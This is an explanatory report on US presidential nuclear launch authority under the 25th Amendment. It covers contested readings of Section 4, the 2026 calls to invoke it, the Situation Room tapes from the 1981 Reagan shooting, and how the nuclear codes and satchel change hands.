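Section 4, which has never been used, applies when a president cannot or will not step aside. The vice president and a majority of the "principal officers of the executive departments" (eight of the 15 department heads) send the same two congressional leaders a written declaration that the president is unable to serve. The vice president then immediately becomes acting president.

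Experts disagree about whether the vice president takes over "immediately" after the officials send their declaration or after congressional leaders receive it. A Yale Law School clinic says in *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (Just Security, 2026) that power transfers when the officials send it. Neale thinks the wording suggests that the leaders must receive it first. The text supports the clinic's reading, because the vice president takes over when the officials "transmit" the declaration. By email the difference is a few seconds. But if nobody can reach the Speaker, or the House has not yet elected one, Neale's reading could leave launch authority for hours with a president whose cabinet had declared him unfit.

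The president can reply with a declaration that "no inability exists." The vice president and a cabinet majority then have four days to repeat their claim, and if they do, Congress decides. The timetable below assumes that the president replies on the first day and that everyone else uses all the time allowed.

| Day | Step | Lawful holder of launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vice president and at least eight department heads send the first declaration | Vice president, as acting president |
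| 0 | President sends a declaration that he is able to serve | Vice president, on the better reading of the text |
| 4 | Deadline for the second declaration | Vice president if they send it; president if they do not |
| 6 | Deadline for Congress to assemble, if it is not in session | Vice president |
| 27 | Deadline for Congress to decide | Vice president if two-thirds of both houses find the president unable; otherwise president |

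If Congress is already in session, its 21 days start when it receives the second declaration, and the longest possible dispute is 25 days. The dispute could end much sooner, because Just Security notes that the president resumes power at once if either house falls short of two-thirds. He also resumes power if Congress lets the time run out. Representative Richard Poff, another of the drafters, saw this as a graceful way to support a president without publicly rebuking the vice president.

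A president who loses the vote can send a new declaration the next morning and start the process again. Repeated appeals would prolong the dispute, but the vice president would remain acting president throughout and so keep launch authority. Bayh expected presidents to be careful about appealing often, because Congress would treat frequent appeals as evidence of their mental state.

### The four days after the president objects

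People disagree about the second row of the timetable. Once the president has sent his declaration, he "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" the vice president and cabinet send their second declaration "within four days." This could mean that he regains his powers as soon as he sends his declaration and loses them again if the second declaration arrives, or that he has to wait and the vice president keeps launch authority in the meantime.

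Brian Kalt, a law professor, writes in his part of Kalt and Pozen that the first reading is wrong, and points out that the drafters wrote "unless" and not "until and unless." That argument is weak on its own, since "unless" can have either meaning. The rest of the section supports Kalt's view more strongly. The vice president takes over "immediately," but the drafters did not use that word for the president's return. If Congress finds the president unable, the vice president "shall continue" as acting president, which makes sense if he never stopped, since nothing in the sentence about the second declaration puts him back in charge. A defender of the first reading could answer that the second declaration is a new declaration of inability, which transfers power just as the first one did.

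The exact wording can't support a strong conclusion in any case. Kalt recounts that a typist dropped the "s" from "departments" in this same sentence, and that congressional leaders noticed the mistake but left it in because they wanted to finish before the summer recess.

When Congress drafted the amendment, the House wanted to give the vice president and cabinet two days to object, the Senate wanted seven, and they settled on four. Feerick's essay on Section 4, also published as the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*, describes the four days as a "waiting period" during which the president stays out of power. Kalt agrees that the drafting history supports this reading more clearly than the text does.

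The section's purpose also supports them. Suppose a cabinet has just declared the president mentally unfit. On the first reading, he could regain control of the nuclear arsenal by signing a letter, and keep it until the same officials signed a second declaration. The drafters probably did not want this, since one of the cases they had in mind was a president too ill to recognise his own illness.

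The vice president therefore very probably holds power lawfully during the four days, but even careful accounts are unclear on this. Neale says in the body of his report that the language "arguably prescribes" a wait of at least four days, while his summary reads as if the president resumes his powers at once. In a later version, the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024), the president resumes his powers if nobody contests his declaration within four days. Goldstein, in *Talking Trump and the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, warns that politicians could exploit common errors about Section 4 to obstruct its proper use.

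A president fighting for his job would have good reason to exploit the dispute over the four days. Kalt imagines him claiming his powers back at once, firing the cabinet members who signed against him and naming loyalists as acting secretaries. Whose signatures count would then depend on the same dispute. On the better reading, he does not yet have the power to fire anyone, so the dismissals are void. If the other reading is right, they are valid and the people he fired cannot sign the second declaration. The country could have two people claiming the presidency, each with a supportive cabinet, and the military would have to choose between them before Congress met.

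Kalt hopes that Congress or the courts would settle the matter quickly, but the courts may be reluctant. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) notes that the Supreme Court tends to avoid questions that the Constitution assigns to other branches, and a president's fitness is one of these. A judge might be more willing to say who holds power during the four days, because that depends on what a sentence in the amendment means, not on the president's state of mind. But even an emergency ruling would probably take many hours.

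If the waiting period is at least four days, it applies even when nobody disputes the president's recovery. A president could wake from a coma, be cleared by his doctors and have his vice president's full support, and the vice president would still have to keep launch authority until the period ended. Neale asks whether the vice president and cabinet could sign a letter agreeing that the president has recovered. The amendment neither provides for such a letter nor forbids it, and it would be odd if they couldn't shorten a period that exists only for their benefit.

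### No vice president, or no settled cabinet

Both sections depend on a vice president who can serve. Goldstein (2020), in *Planning for Presidential Continuity*, credits the amendment with greatly improving how the country deals with a president who cannot do the job, but only when there is a functioning vice president. If the post is empty or the vice president is in a coma, the cabinet cannot start a Section 4 transfer, and a president who knows he is about to become unconscious has nobody suitable to hand power to. The drafters knew about this gap but left it because a longer amendment would have been harder to pass.

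If an explosion leaves the president and vice president unconscious, the Speaker is next in line, but the 1947 succession law does not name anyone to decide that the two are unable to serve. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators think the law implicitly lets the next person in line decide. The Speaker would then be deciding that he himself should have the president's powers. Others want Congress to require a cabinet majority to agree with him, which would be safer and only slightly slower.

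If the president dies while the vice president is in a coma, the vice president automatically becomes president and lawfully holds launch authority while unconscious. Federal law does not specifically provide for anyone to act in the meantime.

The other weak point is the cabinet, because the president can dismiss its members. Wilson fired his secretary of state after hearing that the secretary had been calling cabinet meetings while Wilson was ill. Senator Robert F. Kennedy raised this case when Congress was debating the amendment, and worried that a formal procedure for declaring a president unable to serve might make such conflicts worse. The president keeps all his powers, including the power to dismiss cabinet members, until the first declaration is sent.

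It also leaves an acting secretary in the post, and lawyers disagree about whether acting secretaries can take part. The House committee's 1965 report said they could, Kennedy assumed so too, and Feerick thinks the history supports this view, but some senators had doubts. Suppose the vice president has eight signatures, including that of Todd Blanche as acting attorney general. If Blanche counts, eight out of 15 is a majority and the vice president is acting president. If he doesn't, and his department drops out of the total, the vice president has seven out of 14, which is not a majority, and the president never lost his powers. The history favours counting Blanche, but the president would not concede that.

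Section 4 allows Congress to avoid the problem by creating another body to take the cabinet's place, but Congress has never done so. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic representative from Maryland, introduced bills in 2017 and 2020 for a panel of doctors and former senior officials, chosen by congressional leaders of both parties. According to Feerick's Heritage Foundation essay, each bill had more than sixty co-sponsors, but neither reached a vote of the full House. The president could veto such a bill, and some commentators think that letting people outside the executive branch judge the president would violate the separation of powers. The vice president would still have to agree with the panel before the president's powers could be transferred.

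### What counts as inability

The drafters deliberately left "inability" undefined so that later officials could deal with cases nobody had foreseen. Bayh, for example, said that a president "unconscious for 30 minutes when missiles were flying toward this country" would be unable to serve, however brief the episode. Poff described a president who cannot make or communicate a decision because he is unconscious or paralysed, and one whose mental debility leaves him unable or unwilling to make any rational decision, including the decision to step aside. The drafters did not intend "inability" to cover unpopularity, poor judgment, laziness or impeachable conduct.

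Gustafson (2009), in *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning*, argues that "unable" has to mean different things in Sections 3 and 4 of the 25th Amendment. Under Section 3, a president may declare himself unable for almost any reason, including a colonoscopy. If the vice president and cabinet could apply that standard to him against his will under Section 4, every routine Section 3 transfer would make it easier to force a president out. Gustafson would therefore limit Section 4 to a president too impaired to make or communicate a rational decision to step down.

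The Yale clinic takes a somewhat broader position in Just Security. It would let officials infer a medical problem without a diagnosis, based on a documented pattern of highly erratic decisions or repeated incoherence, as long as they consulted doctors who knew the president's condition. Campos goes much further in *A Constitution for the Age of Demagogues* and would let the other officials remove a president who is "manifestly unsuited" to the job.

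Campos's reading is the weakest, because the drafters considered unfitness in that sense and excluded it. Poff's second case fits the clinic's view well, since a president with serious mental debility may refuse to see the doctor who could diagnose it. But judging a president's condition from his behaviour can lead to mistakes. In 1987 an aide reported that Reagan was "inattentive and inept" and suggested that the new chief of staff, Howard Baker, consider invoking Section 4. Baker watched Reagan at a meeting, found him alert and dropped the idea.

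The amendment gives this judgment to the vice president and cabinet and lets Congress review it, so a duty officer at the Pentagon does not have to choose between these definitions. Once the vice president and cabinet have sent a valid declaration, the vice president has launch authority, even if the officer or legal scholars think the declaration relied on the wrong definition.

### The calls to use Section 4 in 2026

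During the 2026 conflict with Iran, Trump sometimes suggested that the war was already won and at other times threatened to destroy Iran's civilization. Members of Congress and others responded by calling for Section 4 to be invoked. Just Security also cites reports that during an April mission to rescue a downed pilot in Iran, aides kept Trump out of the real-time discussions because they thought his reactions would not help. Aides have no equivalent power over a nuclear order.

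Critics quickly objected to using the 25th Amendment. The Cato Institute's *The 25th Amendment Is an Unlikely and Inapt Solution* (12 April 2026) calls it antidemocratic to remove a president this way for poor judgment or rhetoric, and urges Congress to use its existing powers, including impeachment and control of funding. The Daily Wire's *No, Trump Can't Be Removed Under the 25th Amendment* likewise argues that the amendment covers incapacity, not unpopularity or controversy.

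Under the clinic's standard, the critics are right that the threats alone did not justify using Section 4, because a president can threaten something terrible as a bargaining tactic. A pattern of erratic decisions, backed by medical advice, could justify it, but the vice president and cabinet, who are best placed to establish such a pattern, are usually the president's allies. The clinic knows of only one department head who has reportedly supported using Section 4, Betsy DeVos, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

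Section 4 is also too slow to stop a reckless nuclear order once the president has called to give it, a practical problem missing from both sides' legal arguments. Nine officials would have to learn of the call, agree that the president was unable to serve and send a declaration within the few minutes it takes to give an order. The procedure could protect against such an order only if the officials acted on earlier warning signs.

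Commentators again demanded Section 4 after Trump wagged his finger at a reporter during a press conference on 20 October and told him to "be careful." A White House spokesman replied that Trump "remains in excellent health," according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Faces Calls for the 25th Amendment Over Public Tantrum*. More calls followed a burst of social media posts three weeks later, as Ornedo (2026) reported in *Trump Sparks Calls for the 25th Amendment After Morning Meltdown*. Trump lawfully held launch authority throughout.

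The Democrats' victory in the November elections does not much change who decides a dispute over the president's fitness. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* points out that Congress cannot start the process or make Vice President JD Vance start it. A partisan newsletter, Galenti's *Clinical psychologist begs JD Vance to invoke the 25th Amendment against Trump* (2026), claimed on 28 November that Democrats were preparing a "legislative tool" to deal with Trump's ability to serve. If that means a bill to create a review body like Raskin's, Trump could veto it. With every member voting, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, the same numbers needed to keep Vance in power after a contested transfer. The Democrats will be roughly 30 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

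## The 1981 Reagan shooting and the hours before power could pass

Late in the afternoon of 30 March 1981, President Ronald Reagan, the lawful holder of launch authority, was unconscious on an operating table, and nobody had taken over his powers. The record of how his officials responded is unusually good because Richard Allen, his national security adviser, put his own tape recorder on the table in the White House Situation Room. By custom nobody records anything there, but Allen wanted an account that no one could dispute. The Hoover Institution (2001) published his extracts from the tapes. The Reagan presidential library has since put fuller transcripts online, with some passages blacked out and many speakers unnamed.

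### The afternoon by the clock

John Hinckley shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel at 2:30 p.m. At the White House, National Security Adviser Richard Allen found a crowd of shocked staff and took the people he wanted down to the Situation Room, which was secured by electronic locks. They included Secretary of State Alexander Haig, Treasury Secretary Donald Regan and Fred Fielding, the White House counsel. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, Attorney General William French Smith and Admiral Daniel Murphy, the vice president's chief of staff, soon joined them. Edwin Meese, the president's counselor, and James Baker, his chief of staff, were at the hospital.

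Vice President George H. W. Bush was in Texas. Allen remembered Haig shouting over a bad line for Bush to turn around, but Bush's plane had to refuel first. According to the Reagan Library's *March 30, 1981*, an annotated transcript of the first tape, the plane had secure written communications but no secure voice link. A nuclear decision conference is a spoken call, so Bush could not have joined one from the air without the risk of being overheard.

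The times below come from the tapes, from Allen, and from press clippings and briefings in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Twenty-Fifth Amendment (6 of 8)*, a folder that belonged to the White House lawyer John Roberts. Several are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | Hinckley shoots Reagan |
| About 3:30 | Meese phones to say that Weinberger has "the national command authority" while Bush is away |
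| About 4:00 | Surgeons begin to operate on Reagan |
| Soon after 4:00 | Haig tells reporters that he is in control at the White House |
| About 4:30 | An aide takes away the papers for a transfer of power to Bush |
| About 6:20 | Surgeons finish, or nearly finish |
| 6:30 | Bush lands at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington |
| 7:00 | Bush reaches the White House |
| 3:00 a.m. | Doctors remove Reagan's breathing tube |
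| About 7:15 a.m. | Reagan meets his senior aides and signs a bill on his breakfast tray |

Bush's arrival in the Situation Room did not change who could legally order a launch, though accounts of that day tend to treat it as the end of the danger. Nobody had made him acting president, so he had no power to give the order. Reagan kept that power but could not easily have used it. He was unconscious or unable to speak for about eleven hours, and until his breathing tube came out he communicated by writing notes. If a warning had come at midnight, an aide would have had to read his answers over the phone to an officer who was trying to establish that the president was giving the order.

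### Four meanings of "in charge"

The people in the Situation Room kept asking who was in charge, and they meant at least four different things by it.

| Question | What officials said or did that day | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Who is next in line for the presidency? | Haig put himself third, after Bush | Bush, then the Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill |
| Who commands the armed forces? | Meese and Weinberger said Weinberger, until Bush arrived | Reagan, with Weinberger running the military under him |
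| Who runs the Situation Room? | Haig took the lead | Reagan had given crisis management to Bush days earlier, and it was unclear who stood in for him |
| Who speaks for the government? | Two White House press officers, an aide at the hospital and Haig all briefed reporters | No law covers it, and Meese and Baker were trying to control it from the hospital |

On the first tape, the speakers mix up two of these questions. A man asks in whose hands "it" is now, and makes clear that he means the command structure and not the order of succession. Another voice says the vice president. Someone objects that the vice president isn't there, and the next answer is that the succession goes to the secretary of state. That answer is about the presidency rather than military command, and it gets the order of succession wrong.

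Allen wrote in his Hoover Institution article that the others in the room knew the order of succession better than Haig did, but his own tapes count against this. In the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 2)*, an unnamed speaker tells Weinberger that he has the command authority but that Haig "has the succession authority." Weinberger, or someone answering for him, says he understands. People work out that the Speaker comes next, followed by Strom Thurmond, the president pro tempore of the Senate, only later on the tape, after Haig had misstated the order of succession on national television.

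### Haig's claim

Haig had first made his claim in private. David Gergen, a White House aide, came in to ask whether Reagan was under sedation. Haig thought Reagan was not yet on the operating table, but Gergen told him he was. Haig concluded that "the helm is right here," in his own chair, and that this was so "constitutionally" until Bush arrived. Nobody challenged him. Allen recalled that Haig seemed ready for a quarrel and that there was no point in provoking one.

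Upstairs, a reporter asked the deputy press secretary, Larry Speakes, who was running the government, and Speakes replied, "I cannot answer that question at this time." Haig saw this on the Situation Room's television and rushed to the press room. He told reporters that "constitutionally" the order was the president, the vice president and the secretary of state, and that Reagan would transfer power to Bush if he wanted to. Until then, Haig said, "I am in control here, in the White House," and would check with Bush if anything came up.

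Haig's order of succession was wrong because it left out the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. If the Amars are right that members of Congress cannot lawfully succeed, Haig would have been third, after the president and vice president. But the succession statute would still have given him no power, because it doesn't apply while the vice president is able to serve, and Bush was healthy and on his way back to Washington.

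The rest of Haig's statement was close to accurate if he meant only that he was running the Situation Room. Baker told reporters the next day that he and the other senior aides had agreed to make Haig the "point of contact" at the White House. Officials told the Wall Street Journal, whose article is in the Reagan Library folder, that they chose Haig because he was the senior cabinet member in Washington and that his role was purely administrative. An aide to Haig said that was all Haig had meant.

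Haig's private remark makes his explanation hard to accept in full. No reporter was pressing him when he used the word "constitutionally" about his own chair, and the Constitution does not put a secretary of state in charge of a room or a country because the vice president is travelling. Later that afternoon, the tape recorded him on the phone, irritated, asking someone to explain to the press that he had not meant succession and insisting that he knew "the pecking order." He may have known it all along and spoken carelessly twice, or he may have learned it during the previous hour.

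Haig defended himself in his 1984 memoir, *Caveat*. As Allen quotes it, Haig wrote that Allen called Speakes's performance "very bad" and said they had to do something. Haig replied that they had to get Speakes off, and Allen agreed. Haig wrote that it was essential to reassure the country and the world that the United States had an effective government.

Allen denied that this conversation took place. He had been in the next room on a secure line to Meese, with the recorder beside him, and had not heard what Speakes said. The recording supports him. When Haig complained on the way upstairs that somebody was turning the briefing into a disaster, Allen had to ask who he meant.

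However, Allen's published extracts leave out a remark that helps Haig. In the Reagan Library's transcript of the second tape, Allen apologizes to Weinberger for Haig's statement and explains that he thought Haig "was going to pull Speakes off," which is roughly the purpose Haig described. Haig probably made up or misremembered the dialogue, but his account of why he went upstairs is believable. Reassurance was a reasonable aim after Speakes's answer, and Haig could have provided it by telling reporters that Reagan was still president and that Bush was on his way back.

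### Weinberger's claim

Weinberger's claim matters more for launch authority because he was in the military chain of command and Haig was not. When Haig questioned his preparations, Weinberger said that until the vice president arrived, "the command authority is what I have." Haig laughed, told him to read the Constitution, and added, "We can get the vice president any time we want."

The Pentagon sent the White House its own answer the next morning, along with a 1971 directive that defined the National Command Authority, the old term for the president and the defense secretary or their stand-ins. The accompanying statement in the Reagan Library folder says Weinberger exercised authority over the Defense Department throughout 30 March "subject to the direction of President Reagan."

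This version of his claim is correct. A defense secretary runs the department even while the president is asleep, travelling or busy, and he can make bomber crews readier to fly without a new order from the president. Weinberger did not need Meese's phone call for that, and Meese, a White House adviser outside the chain of command, could not have given him any authority he lacked.

The statement does not support a claim that Weinberger could order the use of nuclear weapons in Reagan's place. Under sole authority, he could do so only if Reagan had given him permission in advance. Reagan may have done so. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 April that every new president signs secret orders that automatically pass certain powers to the vice president or the defense secretary in "limited military situations" such as an attack. Officials said nobody used these delegations on 30 March, and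 the newspaper could not find out exactly what they covered.

Weinberger and Meese were also wrong about Bush. Both talked as if he would take command when he walked in, but the directive's definition does not mention the vice president. According to the Pentagon's statement, a successor to the presidency becomes commander in chief and joins the National Command Authority at the same moment, but Bush had not succeeded Reagan. Unless Reagan's secret orders said otherwise, Bush's arrival did not change Weinberger's authority. Haig had a point when he said that they could reach Bush at any time, because Bush needed a valid transfer of power to take command and could have received one in the air.

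Meese's wording could have misled the officers who would handle a nuclear order. Under the 1971 directive, orders to carry out the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the main nuclear war plan, go from the National Command Authorities through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders. The directive does not state that only the president can start the process. An officer who read it literally, and who heard that Weinberger now held "the national command authority," might have concluded that a nuclear order from Weinberger was valid. General David Jones, the chairman, presumably knew the classified procedures well enough to avoid that mistake, but a colonel on duty might have been less sure.

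Administration officials gave the Wall Street Journal yet another answer, saying that Bush would have made any necessary decisions because the cabinet and White House staff had informally agreed that he would assume presidential power in a major crisis. Such an agreement has no legal force. If incoming missiles had been detected at 5 p.m., some officials could have told officers that Weinberger had command and others that Bush did, while Reagan still held it by law.

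### The alert that Haig denied

In the same press appearance, Haig told the country that "absolutely no alert measures" were necessary or contemplated. Weinberger had already ordered one.

The US military grades its readiness on a scale called Defcon, from five in ordinary conditions down to one for war. In 1981 most forces were normally at five, while the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, was normally at four. Weinberger left these levels unchanged, but early in the afternoon he told Jones to stay in the Pentagon's command center and to put the Strategic Air Command on what he called a "standby alert." He recalled that the Strategic Air Command had gone on alert when John F. Kennedy died. Only commanders were to know, to prevent leaks.

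Before going upstairs, Haig heard Weinberger describe this and asked whether it meant raising readiness. Weinberger said no, but then told the room that the alert had gone from a normal condition to a standby condition, so Haig's denial was wrong even on the facts he had. When Haig came back, Weinberger added that bomber crews already on alert were moving from their quarters to their aircraft, which would save three and a half to four minutes if they had to take off. The nearest Soviet submarine was about two minutes closer than normal.

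"I'm not a liar," Haig told Weinberger, and said that everyone at the table had agreed there would be no increased alert. Weinberger replied that he hadn't known Haig was going to make a statement and that new information was arriving every three or four minutes. He eventually accepted the phrase "an increased degree of alertness," though not a change of Defcon. Haig's best defense is that the official alert level never changed. But "absolutely no alert measures" is much broader than "no change in Defcon," and Soviet intelligence officers who heard it and then noticed crews moving to their bombers could have suspected deception.

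Weinberger's reason for giving the order is less clear. He first told Haig that the submarine had made it seem prudent to save a few minutes. When Haig asked whether the reason was the submarine or the shooting, Weinberger said it was the shooting, and that he would keep the crews there until he knew it was an isolated incident. That evening someone who must have been Weinberger briefed Bush and again gave the submarines as the reason.

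The timings fit the submarine explanation quite well. A missile fired from two minutes closer leaves the bombers two minutes less to escape, and the move gave back nearly twice that. But Weinberger called the approach "not enough to worry about," since Soviet submarines came and went all the time. His better argument, which he made to Haig, was that the risk of a newspaper story or a rumour was much smaller than the risk of not having things in place.

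Even the location of the crews is uncertain. In Allen's extracts, Weinberger puts them in or next to their planes, and on the second tape somebody asks whether the engines will be running and is told "Sure." Later on that tape, Weinberger says he has restricted them to their alert quarters, whereas before they only had to stay on the base. The briefing for Bush, in the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 3)*, describes moving 249 bomber crews to the alert room or ready room, which saved about four minutes. Either Weinberger changed the order during the afternoon or he described it loosely at first. The people arguing about whether the order counted as an alert did not have a clear account of it.

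Weinberger was more cautious with the airborne command post, a Boeing 747 from which leaders could direct a war. It could take off in eight minutes, or five with its crew on board, but he left the crew off because nobody with command authority was there to use the plane. Others worried that people would see it leave, and Allen suggested waiting until dark if it had to move. Officials also cancelled two exercises, one that was to simulate a missile attack on the United States the next day and one that rehearsed presidential succession.

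### Why nobody used the transfer papers

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment had been in force for fourteen years, and officials had never before considered using Section 3 or Section 4. DocsTeach's *Letter to Transfer Power After the Assassination Attempt on Reagan*, a page of documents from the National Archives, reproduces the letter that aides drafted for Reagan but that he never signed.

That letter was for a Section 3 transfer, so it needed Reagan's signature. Reagan was conscious until the anaesthetic took effect, and he winked at Baker on his way into surgery. But he had collapsed shortly after walking into the hospital and needed about four pints of blood. Fielding was still preparing the papers at the White House after Reagan had gone into surgery. Lawyers can prepare the letter before a planned operation.

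A Section 4 transfer could have worked while Reagan was unconscious, and power could probably have passed before Bush landed. It needed Bush and a majority of the department heads, which in 1981 meant seven of 13. Allen lists five of them in the Situation Room: Haig, Regan, Weinberger, Smith and Transportation Secretary Drew Lewis. They would have needed two more by telephone and Bush's agreement through the plane's secure message link. Congress would surely have accepted a teletyped message as a written declaration in an emergency, though a lawyer might have questioned it.

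According to a 1983 account by the New York Times columnist William Safire, kept in the Reagan Library folder, Fielding showed Haig and Murphy the documents for a Section 4 transfer at about 4:30 p.m. Richard Darman, then Baker's deputy, told them that neither the subject nor the papers belonged there, took the papers and locked them in his safe. He feared that news of the discussion would raise doubts about Reagan's condition, and that the cabinet might actually act. Safire relied on a book by the journalist Laurence Barrett, whose main source was apparently Darman.

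Safire was appalled that a mid-level aide had put loyalty to the president ahead of a constitutional procedure. The second tape confirms part of the story and weakens Safire's criticism a little. On it, Haig asks what has happened to the letter and learns that Darman will keep it, and somebody adds that Baker wanted this. Darman may well have acted first, but he had the chief of staff's backing.

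Safire's other complaint, that the president's men never gave the cabinet a chance to consider the question, goes too far for the members who were present, because anyone at the table could have asked for a vote. On the third tape, somebody the others call Bill, probably the attorney general, explains both ways of transferring power and insists that a president cannot pass on some of his powers and keep the rest, because "there's no grey area." The staff made a discussion much less likely, but they broke no rule, since the amendment lets the vice president and cabinet act but doesn't require them to hold a discussion. On the second tape, somebody tells the room that "nobody should say anything about transfer of authority" and that this is not what "the powers that be" want.

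When Baker arrived from the hospital, he said that he expected Reagan to be able to make decisions the next morning, that he thought Reagan would not want the matter "blown up," and that he wanted to play down any talk of succession or incapacity. A speaker who is almost certainly Bush agreed that the more normal everything looked, the better. The officials worried most about a dairy bill that had to become law by the next day. They discussed at length whether Reagan could sign it, approve it orally, have a machine sign it or delegate the signing, and whether Congress could pass it again.

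None of this dealt with the night ahead. Somebody had asked earlier what the Constitution says "when the right man is not available to make a decision," but the transcript records no answer. The same group had prepared for a possible attack, with Weinberger cutting the bombers' launch time by a few minutes. Crews can take off without the president to save their aircraft, but only the president can order them on to their targets. When Weinberger made the change, nobody could lawfully give that order unless one of the secret delegations applied.

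Baker and the other officials had decent reasons to hesitate. An attack was very unlikely, and by evening they knew that Hinckley had probably acted alone. A transfer of power might have alarmed allies and tempted the Soviet Union, which the officials thought might be about to move against Poland. A Section 4 transfer would also not have been easy to reverse if anyone had contested Reagan's return. Their case for waiting would have been stronger if they had also agreed on what to do if a warning came, for instance by having a Section 4 declaration signed and ready to send.

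Reagan signed the bill the next morning. Reporters thought the signature looked wobbly, which Speakes denied. Dennis O'Leary, a doctor and hospital spokesman, said Reagan was "quite capable of making decisions." Reagan had hardly slept, however, and did not yet know that anyone else had been hit.

The question of transferring power arose again on 3 April. Safire, again following Barrett, wrote that Reagan had an unexplained fever and faced an examination that would normally require an anaesthetic or heavy sedation, while the CIA was warning of an imminent Soviet invasion of Poland. Meese, Baker, Darman and Michael Deaver, another senior aide, secretly discussed the amendment and decided against using it because it would undermine their message that Reagan was recovering. They asked the doctors to limit his painkillers. This decision is harder to defend than the one on 30 March, because there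 was no sudden emergency, Bush was available, and a conscious president could have signed a Section 3 letter in a minute. None of the four men had a role under the amendment.

### How such a gap shows itself

Nobody signed or sent a letter transferring presidential power on 30 March, so the official record correctly showed that Reagan held all his powers, but not that he was unable to use them. People's words and actions did show signs of trouble. A press officer could not say who was running the government, two cabinet members contradicted each other about an alert, and everyone waited for Vice President Bush as if his arrival would settle the matter.

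Rumours made this kind of evidence dangerous to rely on. Shortly before 5 p.m. somebody in the Situation Room announced that Jim Brady, the press secretary whom Hinckley had shot in the head, was dead. Allen asked for a moment of silent prayer. Within minutes Haig reported that Brady was not dead, but at 5:19 the wire services carried the false report, attributing it to a spokesman for the Senate Republican leader. A White House press aide then seemed to confirm it, but according to somebody in the room, he had only shaken his head because he did not know what to say.

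Officials in the Situation Room had an open line to the hospital and some of the best communications in the world, but for a while they still believed that James Brady, Reagan's wounded press secretary, was dead. A similar mistake about Reagan would have mattered far more, because officers who believed he was dead would have started taking orders from Bush while Reagan was alive in surgery.

The officials could not tell how long the gap would last either. At about 4:50 they heard that Reagan would be out of surgery in ten minutes, but the surgeons had not yet found the bullet, and the operation went on for about another 90 minutes. Officials who expect such a gap to end within minutes have little reason to start a constitutional procedure, and they may keep expecting that for hours.

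### The shoot-down order and Austin's hospital stay

On 11 September 2001 President George W. Bush was conscious and willing to decide, but he was flying out of Florida on a plane with unreliable telephone links. Vice President Dick Cheney, in a bunker under the White House, told the military it could shoot down hijacked airliners. Both men later said Bush had approved this in an earlier call. The commission that investigated the attacks found no documentary evidence of that call, although the records were incomplete. It confirmed that Cheney called Bush a few minutes after giving the instruction and got his approval.

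Like George H. W. Bush in 1981, Cheney was not in the chain of command that morning. He could relay a president's decision but not make it, and the officers who heard him had no way to tell which he was doing. They didn't refuse the order for that reason, but the air defense staff who received it did not pass it to the fighter pilots over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots would or should act on it. The last hijacked airliner had already crashed before Cheney spoke. A relayed nuclear order should be stopped earlier, because the president has to prove his own identity to the command center.

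In January 2024 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, was out of reach. He went into hospital on 1 January with complications from cancer surgery and was in intensive care the next day. His staff passed some of his powers to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, who was on holiday in Puerto Rico, but did not tell her why. She and the White House learned on 4 January that he was in hospital, and the public learned a day later.

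President Joe Biden lawfully held launch authority throughout, so the harm from Austin's absence would have come in the decision conference. For two days, staff who needed Austin's advice on that call might have lost time trying to reach him in intensive care. Hicks could have taken his place, but neither she nor Biden knew he was too ill to join.

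## Keeping the codes and the satchel with the lawful president

A president with the legal right to order a launch still has to reach the command center and read out a working code. The code card and the satchel are usually close by. When power changes hands, somebody has to give both to the new president and deactivate the old president's codes. In *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*, William Burr (2025) notes that the procedures remain highly classified. Even Burr, who directs a George Washington University project that publishes declassified nuclear documents, has to rely on memoirs and press reports for much of his account.

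### Who issues the codes and who gets a satchel

At least two offices share the work. The White House Military Office provides the aides who carry the satchels. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, runs the command center and writes the rules for handling the codes, which the National Security Agency generates.

In 1965 George McNally, a former head of White House communications, compared the president's codes and the command center's matching copy to "a dollar bill torn in half," with one half at the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) recounts his remark, which he meant as reassurance that a thief could do nothing with the satchel. That slightly overstates the protection, since a thief who had the president's codes could presumably send them. A stronger protection is that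 the Pentagon can discard its copy so that the president's codes no longer match anything. It can do this without recovering a missing code card, as long as someone knows that the card is missing or that its owner has lost the right to use it.

Accounts differ slightly on how many satchels exist. C4ISRNET's *How the nuclear football remains a potent symbol of the unthinkable* (2023) counts three, for the president, the vice president and the designated survivor. The War Zone's *The nuclear football is now following President Joe Biden around* quotes Stephen Schwartz, an expert on US nuclear weapons programs, as saying there are "at least three or four".

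Vice presidents have not always had a satchel. Richard Nixon had his own military aide, and presumably a satchel, when he was Dwight Eisenhower's vice president. John F. Kennedy's aides sent one to Lyndon Johnson, who returned it. Burr found no sign that the next four vice presidents had one. Jimmy Carter, who wanted his vice president to be a partner in national security, gave a satchel to Walter Mondale, and later presidents have kept the practice. A vice president can still refuse the satchel, according to C4ISRNET, but most accept. Burr mentions a code card only for the president, so it is unclear how a vice president who took over suddenly would prove her identity.

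The president must also know how to use the equipment. Eisenhower and an aide showed Kennedy the satchel the day before his inauguration. A year later Kennedy was still asking what to say to the Pentagon's war room to launch a strike, and how the staff there would know he was the president. His naval aide then ran random drills to practise the calls. Ronald Reagan had a briefing on emergency communications a few days before he took office. The following November, more than seven months after John Hinckley shot him, an aide gave him more detail on the satchel's role in releasing weapons, according to the National Security Archive.

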